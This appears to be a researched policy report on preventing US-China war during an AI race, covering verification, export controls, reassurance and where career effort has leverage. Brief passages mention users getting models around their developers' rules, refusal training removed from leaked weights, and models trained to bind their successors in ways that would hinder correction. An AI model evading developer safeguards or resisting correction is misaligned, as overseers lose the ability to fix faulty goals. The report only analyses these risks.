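Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model during training. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check the results against the record. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the parts, repeating 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified part (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could do this on a secure computer that both countries trusted, so that the model never left the site.

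No single verification method has to be perfect if several are used together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches that rely on security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, such as protected whistleblowers. If three independent methods each had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³). Baker and colleagues warn, however, that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary tools.

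Technical progress would also weaken any fixed limit. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would need about a tenth as many in a little over three years. About 10,000 chips could then train it in a month, and inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and renegotiate each time.

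Counting chips reveals little about how an army uses a finished model, so it can't verify a promise like the one Bessent described in Shenzhen. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method that might help. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including the human decision to fire, and give other countries a short code calculated from the record. If those countries later questioned an attack, the army could open the record, and they could use the code to check whether it had been changed. The method would work best after a disputed incident that both sides wanted to settle. It couldn't detect an attack that nobody recorded, or show whether the officer had thought about the decision before firing.

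## What can one government or company do alone, and can it backfire?

Talks and inspections need a willing partner. A government or an AI company can change its own conduct without one, which is quicker, but it can't control how a rival will interpret the change. If a state builds missile defences to protect itself, its rival may see them as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

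### Promising not to dominate

A rival has less reason to attack an AI project if it doesn't expect to suffer from the project's success. *Demonstrating Restraint* sets out ways for the United States to give that reassurance.

In the paper's game-theory model, the rival loses *c* if it starts a preventive war, and a larger amount, *V*, if it waits and the United States then overpowers it. War looks better to the rival if it thinks the chance of American domination is above *c*/*V*.

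Suppose *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, so the rival attacks if it puts that chance above 20 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country such power, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that Washington would then use it. The product is 28 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 50 per cent, the product falls to 17.5 per cent and the rival holds back, although it still has serious doubts about American intentions. But if the rival were already certain of the first two points, reassurance would have to lower the last figure below 20 per cent to prevent an attack. Reassurance is therefore likely to work better early, while other governments still doubt that AI could make any country so powerful.

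Even then, the promise has to hold through changes from AI that nobody has experienced. Penalties for breaking it that look large today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. Leaders also change their minds or lose elections, so a rival that trusts one president still knows little about whether the next will keep the promise.

Spending money on friendly gestures, such as aid or joint research, doesn't prove that a government is restrained. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any American government, and dominating other countries is worth 100 to an aggressive one and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate other countries. The aggressive government can therefore match any gesture the restrained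 one is willing to make.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word could work better, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. A ruined reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it, and other governments would have few ways to punish a country that already dominated them.

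### What could a suspicious rival check?

AI companies write model specifications, which are documents that describe how their models should behave. A company could add a rule that its models must not help violate another state's sovereignty, a principle the United States has already endorsed in the United Nations Charter. This may be the easiest step for a company to take alone. Other countries might even take the rule seriously, since Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

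Anyone can read such a rule, but that doesn't show that the model obeys it. Users have often got models to do things their developers meant to prevent. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Beijing would need to know that the copy on an American military network still followed the rule, and that there was no secret model without it. The US would have to let foreigners examine a classified system to check that copy, and ruling out a secret model could mean tracking computing power across the whole country.

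A model that respects sovereignty could still help build a successor that doesn't. Developers might train each model to work only on successors that respect it too. But that would make it harder for people to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make a bad rule permanent.

Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. Some researchers propose hardware that could prevent AI systems from gaining particular dangerous abilities, though the technology may take several more years to develop. A rival could take a sample chip apart to check for the limits, so it wouldn't have to rely on a promise alone, but it would still have to worry about chips without them. And a system that can't design weapons may still be good enough at general science to make discoveries that people can turn into weapons.

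Laws are public, so a rival can check that they exist. Congress could demand a say before the president uses AI-derived weapons in a first strike, and could receive fuller reports on secret weapons programmes. But such laws can easily leave loopholes. One earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and be over sooner. The president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight leaders in Congress, and can delay that notice. A foreign government can't see whether officials are secretly breaking such rules, and Congress might approve the attack anyway.

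Some of these steps could also alarm the rival they are supposed to calm. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted special rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese analysts might conclude that it had such weapons or expected them soon. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges this danger but argues that the benefit is probably larger, because new rules are only weak evidence of an overwhelming advantage.

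The paper's more speculative proposals are easier to verify, but it is much harder to imagine any government accepting them. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to seize them first, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Another idea is a weapon that can't operate outside a set area. The weapon would only need to detect its location, which is simpler than determining whether someone had attacked its owner. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to agree to such constraints today.

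Most of the evidence is indirect. The paper cites a 2025 survey experiment, which found that the political damage from breaking a promise can make a reassurance believable, and the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Neither case involved a country that had outgrown its rivals. Still, rules in model specifications and closer oversight by Congress require little sacrifice, and a little reassurance may be enough for a rival that is unsure what to believe.

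### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller see an all-out race to AGI as a serious danger. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to get the United States through the transition safely, whoever leads. The country would mainly make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They took inspiration from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, such as second-strike forces, which gave leaders on both sides less reason to fire first in a crisis.

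A country that expects to survive coming second in an AI race has less reason to panic. In the RAND race model, better relations between rivals made restraint easier to sustain by making second place less damaging. Resilience could also make second place less damaging, and it wouldn't require the rival's help.

Mazarr's separate proposal centres on resilience. He would disperse, hide and harden AI facilities and defend them actively. He would also strengthen cybersecurity and essential services across society, train the population, and prepare organisations to keep working when their systems are damaged. An attacker should expect the United States to retain many ways of retaliating. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience as part of competing well in AI. That argument might persuade officials who dislike policies described as restraint.

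A country that can survive retaliation may feel freer to attack, or its rival may fear that it will. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Better hospitals and a stronger power grid are unlikely to alarm China much. A hidden, heavily protected data centre would be more worrying, because it looks like a place to finish a decisive weapon undisturbed. Research on countering AI weapons carries a similar risk, because a team that learns how to defeat an enemy's systems may also learn how to attack them.

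Ukraine offers some evidence that resilience can limit damage. It moved much of its government's data to servers abroad around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion, and ministries kept working after missiles and cyberattacks hit computers at home. Resilience didn't prevent the invasion, though Russian leaders may not have known how resilient Ukraine would be. Measures that protect the public look like the safest place for a government to start, because they are useful in most disasters and hard to mistake for a bid for dominance.

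### Keeping chips from a rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it keeps changing the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip the company had designed to meet earlier limits. Three months later the administration reversed that decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

Washington later licensed some exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that very few had gone to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that licensed chips still weren't moving in September. Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster,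 according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The Commerce Department then tightened the rules on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule intended to stop companies based in China and other restricted countries from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule limits shipments to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires exporters to get new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries already couldn't buy such chips freely (Liu, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026), so the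 new rule mainly addresses access through other companies.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could retaliate strongly by reinstating its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November.

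In Fearon's model, export controls can make war more or less likely, depending on which country expects to fall behind. In the earlier example, a state attacked if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.25. Suppose China is catching up, and American leaders expect their chance to fall by 0.3. Controls that reduce the expected fall to 0.15 would remove an American motive for war. But if China is falling behind and expects its chance to fall by 0.15, controls that increase the expected fall to 0.3 would give China a motive it didn't have before. Controls also weaken one deterrent to a war over Taiwan, since a China that can't buy the island's best chips loses less if production stops.

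There is reasonable evidence that US export controls on advanced chips hurt Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his main problem was the ban on these chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, partly because it used its chips very efficiently. Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which could make later controls less effective.

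There appears to be no study of whether the controls make war more or less likely. The most worrying historical parallel is from 1941. After Japan occupied southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off oil sales. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply. Its leaders chose to fight before the oil ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

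But existing data centres keep running when the supply of new chips stops, so China would fall behind gradually. China can also make its own chips, and both countries now have nuclear weapons. So far the controls have led to threats and trade retaliation but no military action. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the November announcement, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes an unusually warm welcome. It also quotes an economist who thinks Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration, which gives Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* (2026) also describes a Cabinet divided over American chips reaching China.

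Controls are therefore probably less provocative as long as Chinese leaders see them as the work of one faction and expect a long, gradual contest. If those leaders came to think that AGI was close and the controls would make them lose the race, the 1941 parallel would be more relevant.

### Why nuclear peace may allow small wars

States have traditionally protected themselves by building weapons. More American submarines in the Pacific, for example, could help deter China from invading Taiwan by convincing it that an invasion would fail. But a rival may respond by building its own weapons, seek allies, or attack before the build-up is complete. Before 1914, Germany built a large navy, which pushed Britain closer to France and Russia. Some German generals argued for an early war because they feared that Russia's army would be too strong by 1917.

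Nuclear weapons may make large wars rarer but small ones more common, which researchers call the stability-instability paradox. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that if both sides have secure nuclear forces, and each is confident that neither will use them, both may feel freer to fight on a small scale.

Suppose a country would gain 2 from starting a border clash and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If its leaders see a 5 per cent chance that the clash leads to nuclear war, their expected loss of 5 outweighs the gain, so they don't start it. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1 and the clash is worth starting. Ten such clashes would carry about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war (1 − 0.99¹⁰), whereas without the safeguards there would have been no clashes. In theory, a hotline could increase the risk in the same way.

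India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir, and the fighting killed about 1,000 people, possibly more. Indian aircraft stayed on India's side, and the war remained small. The war seems to fit both halves of the paradox. Soviet and Chinese troops also fought over an island in the Ussuri River in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

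The statistics are less clear. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight major wars but more likely to have smaller clashes. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods and found neither effect statistically significant. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states that one war can change the result.

Despite the paradox, it's worth making nuclear crises less dangerous, since a false alarm could start a war that nobody chose. But the paradox does suggest that governments also have to make small attacks unattractive, for example by helping Taiwan defend itself against a blockade. Drones may make that more important, because leaders can use them to start a clash without risking their own soldiers' lives.

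### Is it safer to go faster or slower?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps supports the case for a faster, more transparent AI race, although most people who worry about such a race want it to slow down. She compares the uncertain years before AGI to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. It could predict how sanctions would damage an economy, or warn a leader that a rival would see a blockade as the start of an invasion. Governments and companies could run their own simulations but agree on how to test them, so nobody would have to share secrets. If rivals saw similar forecasts, they might misread each other less often. She acknowledges that such systems could repeat a bad assumption or make an error that grows as officials rely on it.

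Shortening the period of uncertainty would help only if the faster pace didn't raise the yearly risk of war too much. If the period lasts 20 years and the risk is 1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Cutting the period to 10 years lowers the total to about 10 per cent, but if the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk, the total is about 18 per cent again.

The case for speed therefore depends on how long AGI would take otherwise. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, moving faster would shorten the period of uncertainty only a little, and haste is the bigger worry.

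The Cold War supports transparency more than speed, but it also shows that clear information about who is ahead can frighten the side that is behind. American spy satellites showed by 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. That calmed Washington but not Moscow, which now knew that the Americans were aware it was behind. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year, partly to make up for that weakness.

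Brundage gave evidence in 2025 that competition was already making AI companies less careful. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a new model for many months. By 2025, they typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Better testing methods may explain some of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

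Slowing down alone has its own risks, as the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's race model suggests. A company or country with a six-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be ahead, but one with no lead might fall behind, and its government might then be the one that feels threatened. A pause also does little to reassure a rival that can't see it.

Better security would help whether a company speeds up or slows down. Brundage thinks AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. Until they are, an American company that speeds up may also speed up China, and one that slows down may lose its lead to theft. A company can improve its security and publish the results of dangerous-capability tests without waiting for competitors. Publishing would give foreign governments more reliable information than rumours, though it would also show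 them if they were behind.

### Should anyone warn the leaders?

If leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much as RAND's study of preventive attack suggests, even an accurate warning could be dangerous. An adviser who convinces a president that AGI will permanently settle the balance of power also gives the president a reason to stop a rival from getting it.

In Fearon's model, a leader attacks if they expect their chance of winning to fall by more than a threshold, which was 0.25 in this example. A briefing about AGI that raises the expected fall from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore cause an attack. But if the same briefing also raised the leader's estimate of the cost of war from 2 to 3, the threshold would rise to 0.35 and the leader would no longer attack. The rest of the briefing can matter as much as the warning about AGI.

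Keeping quiet isn't a real alternative. AI companies talk openly about building AGI, and Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins. If careful experts say nothing, leaders will still hear about AI from people with something to sell. They may also learn the truth only in a crisis, with little time to check it. Governments that don't take AI seriously won't secure laboratories, regulate dangerous models or set up a way to talk about accidents.

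Experts can instead be more careful about what they emphasise. Warning that AI could escape everyone's control gives rivals a shared problem and, as in Root's model, a reason to cooperate, whereas warning that the winner will rule the world gives them a prize to fight over. Advisers can also explain how uncertain the forecasts are, how hard a disarming nuclear strike would be, and why sabotage might only delay a rival. Experts from both countries could brief both governments on the same evidence, so that neither suspects the other of knowing something it doesn't.

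This works less well for experts who believe that AGI would give one country lasting dominance. Leaving that out of a briefing would mislead the leader, and they would lose trust if the omission came out. They can still tell the whole truth, including that an attack could start a nuclear war. But in their view, part of the danger comes from the facts themselves, and careful wording can't remove that part.

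Apart from RAND's crisis games, there is little evidence on how leaders would respond to such warnings. Informing leaders still seems better than leaving them to learn from slogans, as long as the briefing covers the dangers of attacking as fully as the power of AI.

### The options compared

| Option | Intended effect | Possible reverse effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance through model rules, hardware limits or laws | Rivals fear domination less | New rules hint that powerful weapons are close | Weak; mostly theory, and rivals can verify little |
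| Resilience, including AGI Rideout | An attack achieves less, and coming second is less frightening | Hidden or hardened sites look like a bid for dominance | Moderate for limiting damage, weak for preventing war |
| Export controls on chips | A rival's AI advances more slowly | A rival that fears falling behind acts sooner | Moderate that they hurt Chinese developers, weak on war |
| Military build-up | An attack looks too costly | An arms race, an early attack or more small clashes | Mixed; long historical record, but researchers disagree |
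| Faster AGI development | A shorter period of uncertainty | Weaker safeguards and more fear of losing | Weak; depends on transparency and timelines |
| Slower development by one side | More time for safety, and less fear abroad | The other side takes the lead | Weak; mostly theory |
| Warning leaders about AGI | Better preparation and more cooperation | Leaders see a reason to attack | Weak; scenario studies and crisis games |

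## Why might extra effort make little difference?

Working on a very important problem can still be a poor use of a person's career or a donor's money if marginal leverage is low, meaning that an extra person, dollar or project would make little difference given what others already do. Marginal leverage may be low for great power war because governments already employ thousands of people to prevent one, experts know little about what works, and a few leaders make the decisions.

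### How crowded is the field?

The best-known estimate is in Clare's 80,000 Hours profile. Clare assumes that the American government employs about 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great power war, and that another 10,000 people work on international relations in think tanks and universities. If 5 per cent of each group's effort goes to the specific issues in the profile, the total is:

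0.05 × 250,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 13,000

In Clare's comparison, about 400 people work on existential risks from AI, and about 32 times as many work on great power war. If doubling the effort would solve the same share of either problem, one more person working on AI risk would solve about 32 times as large a share of that problem as one more person working on great power war would solve of theirs.

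The figure of 400 is out of date. 80,000 Hours published it in January 2023, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and excluded roughly 800 people in supporting roles. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cites a 2025 count of 1,100. That count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so 80,000 Hours thinks the real number is a few thousand. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also estimates that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misaligned AI. These later estimates all come from people close to 80,000 Hours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

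The figure of 13,000 is even less certain. Clare gives some firm numbers, such as about 13,000 members of the American Foreign Service and more than 7,000 members of the International Studies Association, but most of these people work on other things. The 5 per cent is a guess that depends on which work counts. A diplomat negotiating a hotline clearly belongs in the total, but people disagree about whether an officer planning the defence of Taiwan reduces the risk of conflict or adds to it.

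The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumed share and with the number of people working on AI risk.

| Share of effort | People on great power war | Ratio to 400 | Ratio to 1,100 | Ratio to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 13,000 | 32.5 | 11.8 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 26,000 | 65 | 23.6 | 8.7 |

With Clare's 5 per cent and 3,000 people on AI risk, great power war is about four times as crowded as AI risk, rather than 32 times. At 1 per cent, the two are about equally crowded. However, the AI figures cover the whole world, while the 13,000 figure covers only the United States. Clare thinks including other countries could double or triple that figure, which would raise the ratio to between 9 and 13. Great power war is probably still more crowded than AI risk, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

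Counting people also assumes that they are all working toward the same goal. Some of the 13,000 want to send Taiwan more weapons, and others think those weapons would provoke the war they are meant to deter. Clare adds that defence companies profit from tension, and that some foreign policy professionals benefit when demand for their work rises. According to an older 80,000 Hours list of pressing problems, existing peace work isn't always aimed at the worst outcomes. Important work may therefore remain undone even though the field is crowded, but the crowding will also make it harder for a newcomer to be heard.

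### What do the experts know?

Clare also worries that even people who reach positions of influence won't know what to recommend, because scholars of international relations disagree about basic questions, including when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomacy make rivals more peaceful.

Scholars can disagree even about what happened in the past. In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases since 1900 in which a state tried to deter an attack on another country it wanted to protect. They judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31. Six years later Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only nine as genuine examples of this kind of deterrence. An adviser who wanted to know how often such threats work would first have to decide which list to use.

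Clare notes that how strong the link between rising powers and war looks also depends on which historical cases are counted. In *Destined for War*, Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. According to Clare, most other analyses find a weaker link.

Forecasting tests also measure what experts know. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. In later tournaments, carefully chosen forecasters working in teams did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The effects of arming an ally or restricting a rival's access to chips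 may take decades to appear.

A few long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over long periods, at least on some slow-moving questions. The test provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict the effects of a policy, which is harder because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

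Officials also make little use of the forecasting methods that do work. Research that Clare cites found that only 10 or 20 American intelligence products, out of hundreds of thousands, cited crowd forecasts in two decades. This could mean that there is an easy improvement to make, or that the agencies don't want it.

Influence is much less valuable when advisers know little about which policies reduce the risk of war. Suppose a policy change lowers that risk by 10 units if an adviser chooses the right direction and raises it by 10 if the adviser chooses the wrong one. An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time lowers the risk by only 2 units on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). At 55 per cent, the average benefit is 1 unit.

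Clare answers that somebody will give the advice anyway, so an adviser should be compared with the person who would otherwise have the job. Being slightly better than that person is a real contribution. In the example, replacing the 55 per cent adviser with the 60 per cent one doubles the benefit, though it adds only 1 unit out of a possible 10. Clare therefore recommends improving decisions case by case instead of campaigning for a fixed set of policies.

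### A long way from the decision

Most people who work on preventing war will never meet the leaders who would start one. Suppose a donor pays for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, and a retired general learns something useful there. The general must interest a serving official, who must persuade a minister, who must persuade the president. Then a crisis must arise in which the idea matters. If each of these four steps has a one-in-four chance of happening, the dialogue would change a crisis about once in 256 attempts.

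Even if an effort succeeded, we might not be able to tell. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By working out which topics were safe to discuss, the scholars may have made it easier for the two governments to agree that May to hold official talks. But the announcement of Claude Mythos had just given both governments a strong reason to talk, and they might have done so even if the scholars had never met.

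Nobody could settle the matter by watching how often wars happen. Suppose the risk of a great power war is 1.5 per cent a year and a programme cuts it by a tenth, to 1.35 per cent, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The usual statistical test would need about this many years of data to detect the change:

4 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.0015² ≈ 26,000

Funders have to judge projects by things they can see, such as who attended a meeting or whether an official asked for a briefing. These may have little to do with the risk of war.

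Work on smaller wars faces the same difficulty, even though there are at least some experiments in that area. Asterisk's *Engineering Peace* finds good reasons to think building trust between communities reduces political violence, but says much more work is needed to show that it prevents war cost-effectively. It quotes Coefficient Giving, which in 2022 was "quite uncertain" how much small programmes such as cognitive behavioural therapy would affect large events like war.

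AI may give people outside government more influence over some of the decisions that affect great power conflict. Almost 70 per cent of respondents to CFR's 2026 survey expected AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. A safety researcher who can reach a chief executive might help decide how fast a company automates its research or how well it protects its models. A rival government would care about both, but the researcher still couldn't stop a blockade of Taiwan.

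### Five risks at once or one at a time?

Someone who worries about war because it could lead to an even larger catastrophe can instead take great power rivalry as given and work directly on one danger, such as biological weapons.

Clare compares the two approaches with a short calculation. Great power conflict could cause an existential catastrophe through conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI or weapons that nobody has invented yet, so lowering tension would reduce five risks at once. But Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing one specific risk by the same amount. Lowering tension then does at most this much good per unit of effort, compared with work on one risk:

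5 / 10 = 0.5

If lowering tension were only 3 times harder, the answer would be 5/3, or about 1.7, and lowering tension would be the better choice. If it were 30 times harder, the answer would be about 0.17. The two approaches are equally good when lowering tension is 5 times harder.

Clare doesn't derive the factor of ten, and says the calculation could easily be wrong. The calculation also assumes that all of each risk comes through great power conflict, which favours lowering tension. Clare estimates that about half of the existential risk from nuclear weapons does. A terrorist group could release a pathogen, or a company could lose control of an AI system, while the great powers were on good terms. If only half of each risk comes through conflict, the results fall by half.

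| How much harder it is to reduce conflict | All of each risk comes through conflict | Half of each risk does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 times | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30 times | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The calculation also depends on the five risks being equally large. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 units, each of the other four is 1 unit, and half of each comes through conflict. Lowering tension then addresses 7 of the 14 units. At ten times the difficulty, it does 0.07 times as much good as direct work on AI (7 / (10 × 10)), but 0.7 times as much as direct work on biological weapons (7 / (10 × 1)). People who think AI is by far the largest danger therefore have the strongest reason to work on it directly, though they might change their minds if they also thought rivalry between governments was its main cause.

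The crowding argument and the factor of ten may partly overlap. If Clare thinks conflict is hard to reduce partly because many people have already tried the obvious things, also multiplying by the ratio of headcounts would count crowding twice.

Clare concludes that most people should work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times as effective at working on great power war. Some people could easily meet that requirement. For example, a diplomat who speaks Mandarin and has spent ten years in Beijing could well be three times as useful in talks with China as in a biology laboratory.

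### Neglected corners of a crowded field

The average person working on great power war may add little, but someone doing more neglected work could add more. Clare thinks the field badly needs people who understand international relations and also know about AI, biosecurity or nuclear security. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* similarly argues that many philanthropists, think tanks and government offices study national competitiveness, but few study how that competition affects the most extreme risks.

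Official talks on AI are one such area, because of the gap between expertise and authority in both governments. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an order to start building a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, but according to Asia Society, several agencies are competing to lead it.

There is no public count of people who know both AI and China well. If there were 200, one more would increase their number by 0.5 per cent, while one more person in a group of 13,000 would increase it by less than 0.01 per cent. The comparison holds only if both groups are working on something equally useful.

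The money is also unevenly spread. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial diplomacy involving the United States receives only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. A grant of $250,000 would increase that total by 6 to 25 per cent. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of this work and asks donors to support it, so it has an interest in describing the work as underfunded. But even if the true figure were five times as high, it would still be tiny.

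In a summary of Clare's earlier report for donors, Founders Pledge also found that nuclear issues attracted more philanthropic money than emerging technologies did, though most of the long-term risk seemed to come from those technologies or from a failure to cooperate. The report warned that grants in this area can do serious harm as well as good, and told donors to look for projects that were unlikely to backfire.

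An area can be neglected for a good reason. For example, few people may work on AI talks with China because experienced diplomats think such talks achieve little. Neglect also doesn't last. A topic that only a few specialists followed in 2022 was on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in 2026, and ambitious people tend to move into topics that have presidents' attention.

### Is a small chance enough?

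Another reply is that a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth the cost, even though any one project will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose a $20 million programme lowers the chance of a great power war by 0.01 percentage points, and that such a war would kill 10 million people on average, because a few enormous wars raise the average far above the typical death toll. The programme would then save 1,000 lives on average, at $20,000 each.

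At $20,000 per life saved, the programme would be cheap by government standards, but the charity evaluator GiveWell thinks some malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. To match them, the programme would have to lower the chance of war by 0.04 percentage points. If it lowered the chance by only 0.001 points, each life saved would cost $200,000. The original $20,000 would rise to $100,000 if the programme had a 40 per cent chance of raising the risk by as much as it might otherwise have lowered it.

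Nobody can tell an effect of 0.04 points from one of 0.001, so this calculation can't show whether the programme does more good per dollar than malaria nets. Counting harm to future generations would make war prevention look better, but people who count that harm usually also think that direct work on AI or pandemics has a small chance of preventing a vast harm. The argument is a good answer to someone who thinks peace work is pointless, but it doesn't show that such work is the best use of the next dollar.

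### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The strongest evidence that outsiders can matter comes from the end of the Soviet Union, the case that opens Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants. In 1991 the country had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of material that could be used to make more, and more than a million citizens working at nuclear facilities. Terrorists or hostile governments might have acquired some of the weapons or hired some of the experts.

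The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the problem. Its best-known report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, came from a Harvard group led by the physicist Ash Carter, later secretary of defence. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for the group to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Carter then helped draft the law that Congress passed before the end of the year.

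Governments did nearly everything after that. Congress supplied hundreds of millions of dollars, and American officials and contractors worked with their counterparts in the former Soviet states. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons on their territory, and Russia took them back. By 2013 the programme had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

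It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the foundations. According to Carter, whom Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the group came to brief them. Earlier that autumn, Nunn had also tried and failed to get Congress to approve a larger package of aid to the Soviet Union. The report may have mattered mainly because it gave him a narrower plan and a convincing reason for other senators to support it.

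Suppose the foundations raised the chance that the law passed in time from 70 to 80 per cent. They could then claim credit for a tenth of the result, about 760 warheads. Some of those would have gone anyway, since Moscow and Washington had signed a treaty in July 1991 to reduce their arsenals. Even a small share of the credit would be a remarkable return on the cost of a task force and a report.

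Open Philanthropy presents the story only as an example of what technology governance can achieve, and admits that it may never fund anything as successful. The story is also a single success, chosen by a funder. A fair test would include foundation-funded reports that senators ignored, but nobody has published a list of those.

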